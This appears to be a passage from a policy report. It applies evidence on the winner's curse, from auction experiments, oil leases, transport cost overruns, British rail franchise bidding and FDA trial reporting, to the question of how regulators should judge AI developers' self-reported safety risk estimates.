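A developer that corrected for the winner's curse in its safety case would state a higher risk. In the earlier example with five equally dangerous systems, the lowest honest estimate was about 15 times too low, so a developer that expected to be chosen only if it had the lowest estimate would need to multiply its figure by about 15 before submitting it. If all five developers did this, their order would stay the same and the winner's figure would be about right. A developer that did it alone would seldom be chosen.

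### Students and executives in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment, with 419 MBA students at Boston University. The students bid on four items, such as a jar of 800 pennies, without knowing that each was worth $8.00. Their average guess was $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about $2.

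The students bid in groups of 4 to 26 and knew how many people they were bidding against, but group size had no significant effect on their bids. They also allowed little for their own uncertainty. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and bids fell by only three cents for every extra dollar in the width of that range. However, a few extremely high bids had a large influence on the average winning bid, and the students saw no results until the end, so they had no chance to learn.

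Kagel and Levin's experiments did give bidders that chance. The experimenters drew a value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it, as in the oil example. After every auction, they showed everyone the bids, the estimates and the true value. Bidders started with some cash and had to stop when they ran out. Over the first nine auctions, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction, and 40% of them went bankrupt. Equilibrium bidding would have earned them an average of $1.90 per auction.

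Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, then tested people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, these bidders earned $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and as a result lost $0.54 per auction. They had apparently learned how to bid in a small group without understanding why it worked.

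When the experimenters announced the lowest private estimate to everyone in the large groups, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction. Theory predicts that rational bidders would have paid $1.78 more. Kagel and Levin attribute the drop to the most optimistic bidders lowering their estimates in response to the announcement.

*A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) reports the experiment that most resembles a competition for the lowest stated risk. Bidders offered to supply an item of unknown cost, and the lowest offer won. Five of the bidders were construction executives with an average of more than 20 years in the industry. In groups of four, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, when equilibrium bidding would have earned $5.42. Students in the same kind of auction lost $0.37, which was not significantly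 different. In groups of seven, which included two experienced students, the executives correctly raised their offers, but only slightly, and their losses grew.

The sample was only five executives, each playing for at most about $100. But they were attentive, and their bids followed their private estimates closely enough to rule out random bidding.

Laboratory bidders improve with enough practice. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, report that average profits became positive after bidders gained experience and the worst overbidders went bankrupt, although profits stayed far below the equilibrium level. Part of that improvement came from the overbidders leaving. In Kagel and Levin (1999), *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, a group of "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome the curse.

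### Oil companies and road builders

Oil companies seem to have done much better than the engineers feared. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compared the bids made on 1,260 offshore tracts between 1954 and 1970 with the value of the oil and gas that the tracts later produced. Before bidding, companies could pay for seismic surveys but couldn't drill, so they had similar but unreliable information. In 1982 dollars, the average winning bid was $6.2 million and the average tract was worth $10.5 million after royalties and costs, so winners made about $4.3 million per tract before paying for their surveys.

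Hendricks and colleagues also measured the curse directly. For each bid amount, they compared the value of all the tracts on which large companies bid that amount with the value of the tracts those bids won. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where up to six large companies were potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more. Profits were still about the same at both levels of competition, which suggests that companies allowed for the larger curse on the more competitive tracts.

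Not every company managed this. Texaco's bids were higher than the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before allowing for the curse. Companies that bid high on the less competitive tracts seem to have overestimated the tracts' value. Oil prices rose sharply after these auctions. If that led companies to extract more than they had planned, their bids would look slightly more cautious in hindsight than they were.

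Even a company that understands the winner's curse can misjudge its size. Kagel and Levin's survey describes an earlier study of offshore leases in which tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average. The researchers' preferred explanation was that companies had expected fewer rivals, because most tracts drew fewer than six bids.

Highway contracts provide weaker evidence. If contractors correct for the curse, adding bidders can make a road more expensive, because each contractor raises its price to allow for a larger mistake. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, found this pattern in a large subset of New Jersey's auctions. Earlier drafts gave different estimates of how much the median cost rises when the number of bidders goes from three to six, about 30% in Hong (2000) and about 15% in Hong and Shum (2001).

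These figures come from a model that assumes contractors bid rationally, so they estimate the size of the correction under that assumption but don't independently test whether contractors make it. The same limitation applies to the estimate in *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement* (De Silva and Rosa, 2025) that low bids on a typical Oklahoma bridge project would be 4.4% lower without the curse. Currier (2025), using data on nearly all US state highway auctions from 2002 to 2024, finds that an extra bidder lowers prices by 10% on average, so if contractors do correct for the curse, the ordinary effect of competition usually outweighs the correction. The oil study is more convincing because it compares bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth.

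Dyer and colleagues asked people in the construction industry, including the executives themselves, how executives who bid so badly in a laboratory stay in business. Part of the answer is that real contractors' costs differ, so the lowest bidder may simply have the lowest costs. One executive, after hearing the experiment's instructions, asked what his overhead was supposed to be. Contractors can also recover some losses by renegotiating, though everyone interviewed described a project that had lost a lot of money.

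Dyer and colleagues' main explanation is that the executives had learned rules of thumb that worked for the jobs they knew but were no use in an unfamiliar auction. A firm that never learned such rules would eventually go bankrupt. The researchers therefore expected the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets, in markets with high turnover, and where participants take part too sporadically to learn much. Frontier AI is a new market, and its products change so quickly that a rule of thumb learned on one model may not suit the next.

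### Would an AI developer learn to correct?

An oil company that bids too much for a lease pays the whole excess itself. If it could pass the loss on to somebody else, it would have less reason to shade its bid. Hansen and Lott argued in 1991 that the bidders in Kagel and Levin's laboratory experiments might have been overbidding rationally, since they could keep their winnings but couldn't lose more than the cash in their accounts. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the bidders had enough cash at stake to make overbidding a bad strategy. Lind and Plott, in *The Winner's Curse*, repeated the experiments with bidders who had agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands, and the results were largely the same.

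Limited liability therefore doesn't explain why the laboratory bidders lost money. But Kagel and Levin accept that someone with nothing to lose should overbid in a single auction, and an AI developer facing a catastrophe could be close to that position. Suppose approval is worth $20 billion to a developer, a catastrophe would do $3 trillion of damage, and the developer can lose at most the $300 billion it is worth. Leaving aside the benefits to customers, release is worthwhile overall only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 150, but it is worthwhile for the developer's shareholders if the chance is below 1 in 15. Stricter liability rules could make the developer pay for more of the damage, but only up to what it is worth.

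Wanting to avoid a catastrophe doesn't protect developers from the winner's curse. Developers may care about more than their shareholders' money. Their staff would live with the consequences of a catastrophe like everyone else, and many of them may want to avoid one even at great cost to the company. But bidders in laboratory auctions also had every reason to avoid the winner's curse, and they still overbid.

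A bid also differs from a stated risk because the winner of a first-price auction has to pay what it bid. A developer that lowers its stated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves its chance of approval without paying anything more. Even a developer that would bear the full cost of an accident could gain from understating its risk, if it thought the release was worthwhile. A careful bidder that loses an auction to a reckless one keeps its money while the reckless bidder overpays, but a careful developer that loses approval to an optimistic one also loses customers and revenue to it.

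AI developers would also get much less feedback than oil companies did. An oil company had five years to explore a lease, and companies drilled about three quarters of the tracts they won. The larger companies bid on hundreds of tracts, so they could compare many of their estimates with results. If a developer states a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 150,000 and is right, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99.99%. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, which is 15 times higher, the chance is still 99.9%. To be 95% confident from its record alone that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

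Smaller failures provide more feedback. Developers can see how often users get round a safeguard, and OpenAI started to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. With enough incidents, a developer could learn how optimistic its estimates of common failures tend to be, but it might not be able to apply the lesson to catastrophes. Kagel and Levin's bidders couldn't apply what they had learned in groups of four to groups of seven, and a catastrophe may differ from a routine failure much more than those auctions differed from each other.

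A regulator that chooses the lowest stated risk is much like the winning bidder in an oil auction. It acts on the most optimistic estimate, and the public it represents bears most of the loss if that estimate is wrong. So it has a stronger reason than the developer to correct for the winner's curse, although it would get no more feedback about catastrophes than the developer. Unlike a bidder in a sealed auction, it can see every estimate before it decides. Bazerman and Samuelson note that when bidders are equally well informed and their errors are independent and unbiased, the average of their estimates is the best guide to the prize's value. AI systems differ, so a regulator couldn't assign every developer the average risk, but it could ask a developer whose estimate was far below the others to explain the difference.

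## Do public contracts go to the most optimistic proposal?

Public transport projects usually cost more than their promoters forecast, and new railways usually carry far fewer passengers than forecast. Governments would get these results if they tended to approve the most optimistic proposals, whether the promoters had lied or made honest mistakes, so the results alone don't show how much promoters exaggerate to win. British rail contracts show more directly how optimism can help a bidder win, because companies compete for them by promising the government a share of revenue they have yet to earn.

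Public projects resemble AI safety cases more than oil leases do, because the promoter of a railway can often leave taxpayers to pay for overoptimistic estimates, while an oil company has to pay for its own. Public projects also provide better evidence than safety cases, since a few years after a railway opens anyone can check what it cost and how many people use it.

### Overruns on railways, bridges and roads

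The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013, first published in 2009) compares the costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the forecasts on which governments decided to build them. It also compares actual and forecast traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries.

| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Projects with traffic data | Average traffic against forecast |
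|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 25 | 51.4% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | – | – |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 183 | 9.5% higher |

Even excluding inflation, nine in ten projects went over budget, and forecasts became no more accurate over the 70 years covered. Rail passenger forecasts were, on average, about twice the actual numbers. The Channel Tunnel's owner told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast.

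Flyvbjerg considers three explanations. He rejects honest technical error because honest forecasters would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and would improve with experience. He accepts that people are prone to unconscious optimism, but doubts that a whole profession could fool itself for 70 years. That leaves strategic understatement, in which promoters are deliberately optimistic because it helps them win. Projects compete for limited funds, so a promoter who reports the full cost risks losing to one who doesn't.

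Flyvbjerg argues that, other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those whose promoters most understated costs and overstated benefits, so they go on to have the largest cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. He calls this "survival of the un-fittest". Other things are seldom equal, though, and a project can also look best because it is good.

### How honest forecasts can produce overruns

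Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, accept that overruns are common but reject Flyvbjerg's argument that they must come from deception. Honest errors balance out across all proposed projects, but Flyvbjerg's data cover only those chosen for construction, and a project is more likely to be chosen if its cost estimate is accidentally low. This selection effect, known as the optimizer's curse, can produce overruns without deception.

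In their model, each proposal has a true payoff X, which nobody knows in advance, and a forecast payoff Y. The government tends to approve proposals whose forecasts exceed a cut-off c, although politics and other influences can also affect the decision. The forecasts are unbiased, so the error Y − X averages zero over all proposals. Among approved projects it averages more than zero:

E(Y − X) = 0, but E(Y − X | approved) > 0

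The reason is the same as with a fixed risk limit. Errors in a proposal's favour help it pass, and the average error among approved projects grows as the cut-off rises. If a government reacts to overruns by demanding better forecast returns, the forecasts for the projects it approves will therefore look even more biased. This happens as long as the forecast has some influence on approval, even if other factors matter too.

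To estimate how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and chose the 100 projects with the highest ratio of forecast benefits to forecast costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures were about 30%.

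Choosing a smaller share of the projects made the bias larger. This test used a pool of 4,610 projects, made by copying the list ten times, and set the standard deviation of the errors at 40%. The top 10% cost almost 40% more than forecast, and the forecasts overstated their benefits by almost 30%. The simulation involved no lying, yet the cost overrun was close to the 45% that Flyvbjerg found for rail.

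The simulation fits some of Flyvbjerg's data less well. The average rail forecast was more than 100% above actual passenger numbers, compared with 30% in the simulation. Selection alone could explain a gap that large only if rail forecasts were much noisier than the simulated ones, or governments much choosier. Road traffic was slightly higher than forecast, which is hard for both sides to explain. If governments had used traffic forecasts to decide which roads to build, both honest selection and deception should have produced overestimates. Perhaps the forecasts had little influence, or forecasts for all roads, built and unbuilt, were too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite some studies in which the ratio of benefits to costs affected which projects governments chose, and others in which it had little or no effect. They argue that cost, at least, almost always matters, because money is scarce.

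They also defend choosing by forecast against Flyvbjerg's criticism that cost-benefit analysis based on such poor forecasts is "garbage in, garbage out". In the simulation, the chosen projects were still much better on average than projects picked at random, even when the errors were large.

This defence assumes that better projects tend to get better forecasts. Random errors of similar size don't undermine this assumption, but lies could. If the promoters of bad projects exaggerate enough to make those projects look better than good ones, choosing by forecast could be worse than choosing at random. So it matters how much of the optimism is deliberate. The simulation can't settle that, and Eliasson and Fosgerau write that "we can refute the argument of Flyvbjerg, we cannot refute his conclusion".

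### Telling error from deceit

The most direct way to test the selection explanation would be to build some randomly chosen rejected projects and see whether their forecasts were too pessimistic, but no government is likely to pay for that.

Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs only finished projects. An excellent project can win approval with an accurate forecast, but a poor one needs a forecast that is much too favourable. If selection explains the optimism, the forecasts should therefore have been most inflated for the projects that turned out worst. Lying by promoters would produce the same pattern, because a bad project needs a bigger lie than a good one. The absence of this pattern would count against the selection explanation, but its presence would not rule out lying.

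Independent forecasts for every proposal, made before anyone picks a winner, would be more informative. If the promoters' figures were more favourable than those forecasts across the whole field, the choice of winner could not be the reason. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a small example from the 2012 West Coast rail competition in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). Before the government chose a winner, its technical adviser, Atkins, sharply reduced the revenue growth that both leading bidders expected from marketing and better services. That suggests both were optimistic, but they could have been sincere, and Atkins could have been too cautious. When one bidder used higher passenger numbers than the government had assumed, Atkins concluded that the evidence supported about two thirds of the increase.

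It would also help to know whether promoters forecast differently when they have to cover overruns themselves. A difference would suggest exaggeration, since random error shouldn't depend on who pays, but promoters with their own money at stake might also take more care.

The best evidence of deceit so far is that some of the people involved have admitted it. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. One local planner said that planners often know the real cost and that the budget is too low, but find this hard to tell politicians and private partners, who know that a high cost makes national funding less likely. Another interviewee said promoters had to show all the benefits because their project was "up against other projects and competing for scarce resources". In 1990, Martin Wachs had reported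 similar findings about American public transport.

The interviewees generally thought consultants behaved with integrity. But one project manager described a "grey zone" of doubtful projects that consultants had a financial incentive to keep going. In such cases a consultant may make a series of defensible choices that all favour the client, and it is hard to tell at what point these stop being honest judgements.

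These interviews show that some promoters knowingly understate costs, and why, but not what share of the average overrun this causes. Flyvbjerg goes too far in treating them as proof that honest error and unconscious optimism are not the cause in highly political projects. Either could affect the same forecast as deliberate understatement, and so could both.

A government needs to know how much of the optimism comes from lying and how much from choosing honest forecasts that happen to be too low, because the remedies differ. Penalties for lying would not fix the honest errors. Adding the same percentage to every cost forecast would make budgets more realistic, but it would not change which projects rank highest.

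### Three early exits on the East Coast line

From the mid-1990s, the British government let private companies run passenger trains under contracts called franchises, which typically lasted seven to ten years. On profitable lines, bidders competed largely on how much they promised to pay the government. A company that forecast more passengers could promise more, so winning depended partly on the forecast.

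Three operators in a row left their contracts early on the East Coast line, which links London with the north-east of England and Scotland. Great North Eastern Railway (GNER) had run the line since the 1990s and won it again in 2005. Railnews' *GNER era ends as National Express wins prize* (2007) reports that GNER had gone from receiving a large subsidy to paying the government. Its parent company got into financial difficulty 18 months into the new contract, and the Department for Transport negotiated an end to the contract.

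National Express took over the East Coast rail franchise in 2007 after promising to pay £1.4 billion over seven and a half years, then a record for a rail franchise. According to the National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011), this was not the highest of the four final bids. The highest bid lost because the Department for Transport also considered the quality of each bidder's plans. Within about a year, the department was discussing cost cuts with National Express. In 2009 the company refused to provide more money, and the state took over the trains.

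According to the audit office, the franchise failed mainly because its business plan couldn't survive an economic downturn. The department had not tested the bids against one, because forecasters thought it very unlikely that annual growth would fall below 1% by 2010. The auditors considered this reasonable, given the financial protections in the contract. *MPs slam DfT over East Coast rail franchise failure* (Johnstone, 2011) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was more critical, faulting the department for weak checks on the bids and putting the possible loss at up to £410 million.

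The recession reduced revenue across the railway, and the department considered five of the other fifteen franchises to be at high risk too. The collapse is therefore only weak evidence that National Express had been more optimistic than its rivals, but it is better evidence that bidders risked little money by being too optimistic. If the franchise failed, National Express was liable under the contract for £31 million plus whatever remained of a £40 million loan to its subsidiary, which came to at most £71 million, or about 5% of what it had promised to pay.

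Stagecoach and Virgin took on the line together in 2015, and by January 2018 they were also due to leave early. Railnews (2018) reports that Stagecoach's chief executive blamed delays in upgrading infrastructure and that Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, put the companies' loss at £100 million. Critics called the early exit a bailout, which the department denied. The three operators left for different stated reasons, so their early exits don't prove that all three overbid.

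### Low bids and renegotiation

A bidder may make an optimistic offer because it expects to change the terms later. It hasn't misjudged the cost, so it doesn't suffer from the winner's curse. It offers a price it never intends to keep to and beats an honest rival that offers a realistic one.

In February 2009, National Express asked for easier terms, including lower payments. The department refused because it expected other struggling operators to ask for the same, and the National Audit Office estimated that this could have cost taxpayers £200–450 million. The department then offered to release National Express from the franchise in return for £200 million and the company's two other franchises. National Express rejected the offer and proposed a lower one.

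HuffPost's *East Coast Rail Deal 'Cost Taxpayer £30m'* reports that the department turned down £150 million, terminated the contract and received £120 million. It accepted the smaller sum to discourage other companies from seeking similar deals. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee nevertheless said its handling of the exit had created a "moral hazard", meaning that companies might take bigger risks, expecting others to bear the losses. National Express kept its other franchises for the time being, and the department assured the company that it could bid for new ones.

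The department had to negotiate knowing that the law required it to keep the trains running. A regulator could face a similar constraint if a developer revised its risk estimate upwards after hospitals and businesses had come to depend on its system. Withdrawing the system would then disrupt their work, and a developer that foresaw this would have less to fear from giving a low estimate at first.

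Some rail contracts automatically compensated optimistic bidders. Under an arrangement called "cap and collar", the government reimbursed 80% of any shortfall between an operator's actual revenue and the forecast in its bid, starting in the fourth year. Suppose a company forecast £100 million a year more than it expected to earn and promised the extra money to the government. From the fourth year, it would get £80 million a year back. The department came to worry that this encouraged over-optimistic bids.

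Renegotiation doesn't always favour the low bidder. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway paving contracts in California, where the state and the contractor often have to agree changes after work begins. They found that contractors anticipate these changes when they bid, and that the costs of adapting, such as disruption and disputes, accounted for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. If all the bidders can foresee such costs, they can include them in their prices, and the state pays the expected costs whoever wins.

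### The West Coast competition of 2012

The department tried to make bidders for its next big franchise, the West Coast line, bear more of the cost if their bids proved too optimistic. The line runs from London to Glasgow and had revenue of £720 million in 2009–10. The new contract was to last more than 13 years, which let bidders promise growth far in the future.

The department replaced cap and collar with compensation tied to the national economy. If growth fell far enough below the official forecast, the government would cover 80% of the revenue lost as a result. If an operator's marketing brought in fewer passengers than promised, the operator would bear the loss. This protected bidders against misjudging the economy, an error they were all likely to share, while leaving each responsible for its own forecasts of what it could achieve.

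The second safeguard was a loan from the operator's parent company, guaranteed by a third party, to cover losses and secure the promised payments. A riskier bid would need a larger loan. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), written by Sam Laidlaw, a businessman on the department's board, explains how officials were supposed to calculate the loan's size. Atkins would first replace each bidder's optimistic assumptions about revenue and costs with its own. Officials would then run the adjusted figures through 500 possible paths for the economy and count how often the operator defaulted. If it defaulted in more than 22 paths (4.4%), they would increase the loan until the rate fell to that level.

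Bidders received a simplified table instead of the model. Suppose a bidder expected a 5% profit margin and Atkins marked down its figures by £300 million, mostly towards the end of the contract. The first £70 million would require no loan, and the remaining £230 million would require a loan of 60% of that amount, or £138 million. In principle, a company that expected optimistic forecasts to increase the loan it needed would forecast more carefully.

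First Group won the competition in August 2012 by offering payments worth £5.5 billion in present value, £600 million more than Virgin had offered. The two companies' revenue forecasts were similar until 2016–17, after which First expected much faster growth in passenger journeys. The government had particular reason to be wary of promises for the later years, because by then an operator could have made a good profit and would have less to lose by abandoning the contract.

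Virgin sued, and the department cancelled the competition in October after finding serious errors in how it had set the loans. The department's model gave the loan in 2010 prices, but officials read the result as though it already included future inflation. The National Audit Office reports that correcting this error alone would have raised First's calculated loan from £252 million to about £355 million.

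Officials had also used two different figures for how strongly passenger numbers respond to economic growth, 1.8 to adjust the bids and 1.4 to calculate the loans. Had they used 1.8 for both, some loans would have been two to three times as large as the department requested. Accountants working for the Laidlaw inquiry estimated that, if 1.8 was right, the chance of default with the requested loans could be about 30%, not 4.4%.

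A committee of officials then abandoned the formula. It lowered First's loan from £252 million to £190 million, after allowing for £10 million of equity from First, and raised Virgin's from zero to £40 million. Laidlaw found that those present had discussed whether a larger loan might drive First out of the competition. They also thought it odd to ask Virgin for nothing. None of the 14 people at the meeting mentioned the guidance the department had sent bidders. Officials later told ministers, wrongly, that First's loan kept its risk of default at 4.4%.

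Laidlaw saw no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin, but he had not been able to fully search officials' emails. MPs on the Transport Committee later called for a full search to establish whether anyone had manipulated the outcome in First's favour, according to UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*.

Even a correct calculation might not have made the bids much more realistic. The department didn't share its model, partly because officials feared that bidders would challenge it, and bidders couldn't predict how Atkins would adjust their figures. So bidders submitted their forecasts without knowing how large a loan an optimistic forecast would require.

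The ranking also rewarded optimism. In earlier competitions, the department had compared the risk-adjusted payments that each bidder was likely to make. This time it used the adjustments only to set the loans and ranked the bids mainly by the payments promised. Virgin scored higher on deliverability, but the department ignored those scores if two offers were more than £200 million apart. The extra passengers First forecast therefore counted in full towards its victory, even though Atkins thought them doubtful. A regulator would make the same mistake if it had an assessor correct each developer's risk estimate, used the corrected estimates only to decide how much insurance each developer needed, and then licensed the developer with the lowest uncorrected estimate.

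First never ran the line under that contract, so nobody found out whether its forecast was too high. Laidlaw took no view on who would have won without the errors. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had warned that if passenger numbers responded more strongly to the economy than modelled, the necessary loans would probably be larger than bidders could provide. The department would then have had to accept a greater risk of default or lose bidders. An AI regulator that asked developers for financial security against a catastrophe would face the same problem on a larger scale, since the damage could exceed everything a developer owns.

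## What does drug approval show about claims made by applicants?

Drug companies, like rail bidders, supply most of the evidence for their own applications, and their claims tend to be more favourable than other people's findings about the same drugs. Two kinds of regulatory check make this difference measurable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees trial results that companies leave out of medical journals. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for a drug, used to commission an independent estimate of the drug's value for money alongside the manufacturer's. Having both estimates is similar to having two safety cases for the same AI system, one from the developer and one from somebody with no stake in approval.

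### How the FDA judges a drug

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and for a suitable dose, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. The most reliable trials randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which. The company, called the sponsor, pays for and runs the trials.

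The FDA limits how a sponsor can present its trial results. As Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, the agency receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts. The plan names a primary outcome, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale. If the drug doesn't improve those scores but patients sleep better, the sponsor can't present the trial to the FDA as a successful test of the drug's effect on sleep. The sponsor must also report every phase 2 and phase 3 trial to get the drug approved, and it gives the agency data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians can analyse themselves. However, the sponsor still writes the plan and chooses the dose, the patients and the number of trials.

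Drug approval is an example of threshold approval. The FDA asks whether there is "substantial evidence" that a drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A new antidepressant doesn't have to beat existing ones, and the agency can approve any number of them. Companies compete afterwards, when doctors choose what to prescribe. Doctors get much of their information from journals, where the FDA's rules don't apply.

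### Antidepressant trials in the journals

In 2008, Turner's group took every relevant trial of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's review documents, looked for the matching journal articles, and compared the two. In 2022 they did the same for four newer antidepressants. A trial's effect size is the difference in average improvement between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores.

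| | 12 older drugs | 4 drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 37 | 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly all the positive trials were published in journals, with the same result the FDA had found. Most of the others were either not published or published as successes. Among the newer drugs, six unsuccessful trials went unpublished, and two more were published together in one article that reported a positive combined result. Its authors had changed how they accounted for patients who dropped out. Under the method used in the FDA's reviews, the two trials combined did not show a significant benefit. The article did not present the individual results, neither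 of which was significant, until the fifth page of its results section.

Turner and colleagues think that new laws and journal policies, which made companies register trials publicly, explain much of the improvement. That is plausible for the share of failures that companies published, but the gap in effect sizes may also have shrunk because the newer trials were three times as large. Small trials have larger random errors, so the ones that succeed overstate the drug's effect by more. A rough calculation for trials with two equal groups suggests that statistically significant trials of the older size would overstate the effect by about 0.14, and those of the newer size by about 0.05. Journals would therefore have become more accurate even if companies had kept hiding failures at the same rate.

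The worst case among the newer drugs was vilazodone. Its makers ran seven trials, and the five that failed did not appear in a journal. A doctor who searched the literature would have found only the two successful trials and an effect size of 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's documents.

The FDA knew about the failures when it approved vilazodone in 2011. It had some reason to discount them, since both successful trials tested 40 milligrams a day and three of the five failures tested only 20 or less. But a standard of two successful trials is weaker if a company can keep trying. By the usual test of significance, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking better than placebo in any one trial. Its chance of succeeding twice in two trials is 1 in 1,600, but its chance of succeeding at least twice in seven is about 1 in 80. The FDA can allow for this because it knows how many trials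 there were, but an AI regulator could not if it saw only the tests a developer had chosen to include in its safety case.

### Rival antipsychotics

A placebo trial shows how a company presents its own drug, but when a trial compares two companies' drugs, both have a stake in the result and either can pay for the trial. Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics in 2006 and found that olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine and quetiapine beat olanzapine, which they made the title of their paper. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a later review, cites evidence that results favoured the company that paid in nine out of ten trials, so trials with different sponsors contradicted each other. In the review's own, smaller sample of company-funded trials, the funder's drug came out ahead in five of six.

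The selection of good drugs does not easily explain these contradictions, because if one drug really was better, both companies' trials of the pair should have favoured it. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying data. It can give the rival drug at a dose that is slightly too low, which makes it less effective, or too high, which makes its side effects worse. It can also choose patients who suit its own product, or emphasise the outcome on which its product did best.

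The pattern may depend on what the trial measures. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* compared trials in which people knew who was taking which drug with trials in which they didn't. It found that neither kind favoured the sponsor's drug on average when the outcome was how many patients stopped treatment for any reason. Whether a patient stopped treatment leaves little room for interpretation, far less than an overall verdict on which of two drugs did better.

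Evidence from the rest of medicine supports the less flattering findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on how sponsorship relates to trial findings for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review drew on 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer had more favourable results on whether the product worked, and more favourable conclusions, than other trials. Their conclusions also matched their results about 17% less often, although that figure comes from only six papers.

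Companies might get better results partly because they invest in products that work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that standard checks for bias, such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random, did not explain the difference. Company trials can follow good methods and still favour the company, perhaps because the bias lies in the choice of question. An assessor who checked only whether an AI developer had run its tests properly could miss the same kind of bias.

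### Why promising drugs disappoint in phase 3

Sponsors can also mislead themselves, just as a regulator can by picking the lowest risk estimate. A company tests many drugs in phase 2 and takes the most promising into phase 3, where the results are often worse.

Suppose a drug's true effect size is 0.24, the average for the newer antidepressants. The company runs a phase 2 trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 on placebo, so the measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.2. It goes ahead to phase 3 only if the measured effect is at least 0.3. About 38% of such drugs would pass. Their results would average 0.44 in phase 2 but 0.24 in phase 3, so they would seem to have lost almost half their effect even though nothing had gone wrong in either trial.

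The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* describes products whose promising phase 2 results were not confirmed in phase 3. Fourteen of the products did not work as hoped, one was unsafe, and seven had both problems. The FDA picked these cases for their disappointing results, so they can't be used to estimate how common such results are. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail during or after their pivotal trials, the main trials meant to support approval. Most of those failures never appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

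Factors besides chance also contributed to the differences between phase 2 and phase 3 results in the FDA's cases. *22 case studies where phase 2 and 3 results diverge*, published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency's explanations. Bitopertin produced short-term results in phase 2 that did not lead to a long-term benefit. Eli Lilly's semagacestat had toxic effects that phase 2 had not uncovered. Aliskiren failed despite already being approved for another condition. A larger phase 2 trial would have reduced the random error but might still have been too short to detect a slow-acting harm.

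A drug company that took its phase 2 results at face value would lose money on phase 3, so it has a reason to be sceptical. It also finds out within a few years whether it was right. An AI developer whose early tests make a model look safe has no equivalent of phase 3 to correct that impression, unless somebody requires one.

### The FDA's move to one trial

The same reasoning supports asking for a second pivotal trial, in case the first result was lucky. From the 1960s the FDA usually expected two. On 18 February 2026, its commissioner, Martin Makary, and his deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one would now be the default.

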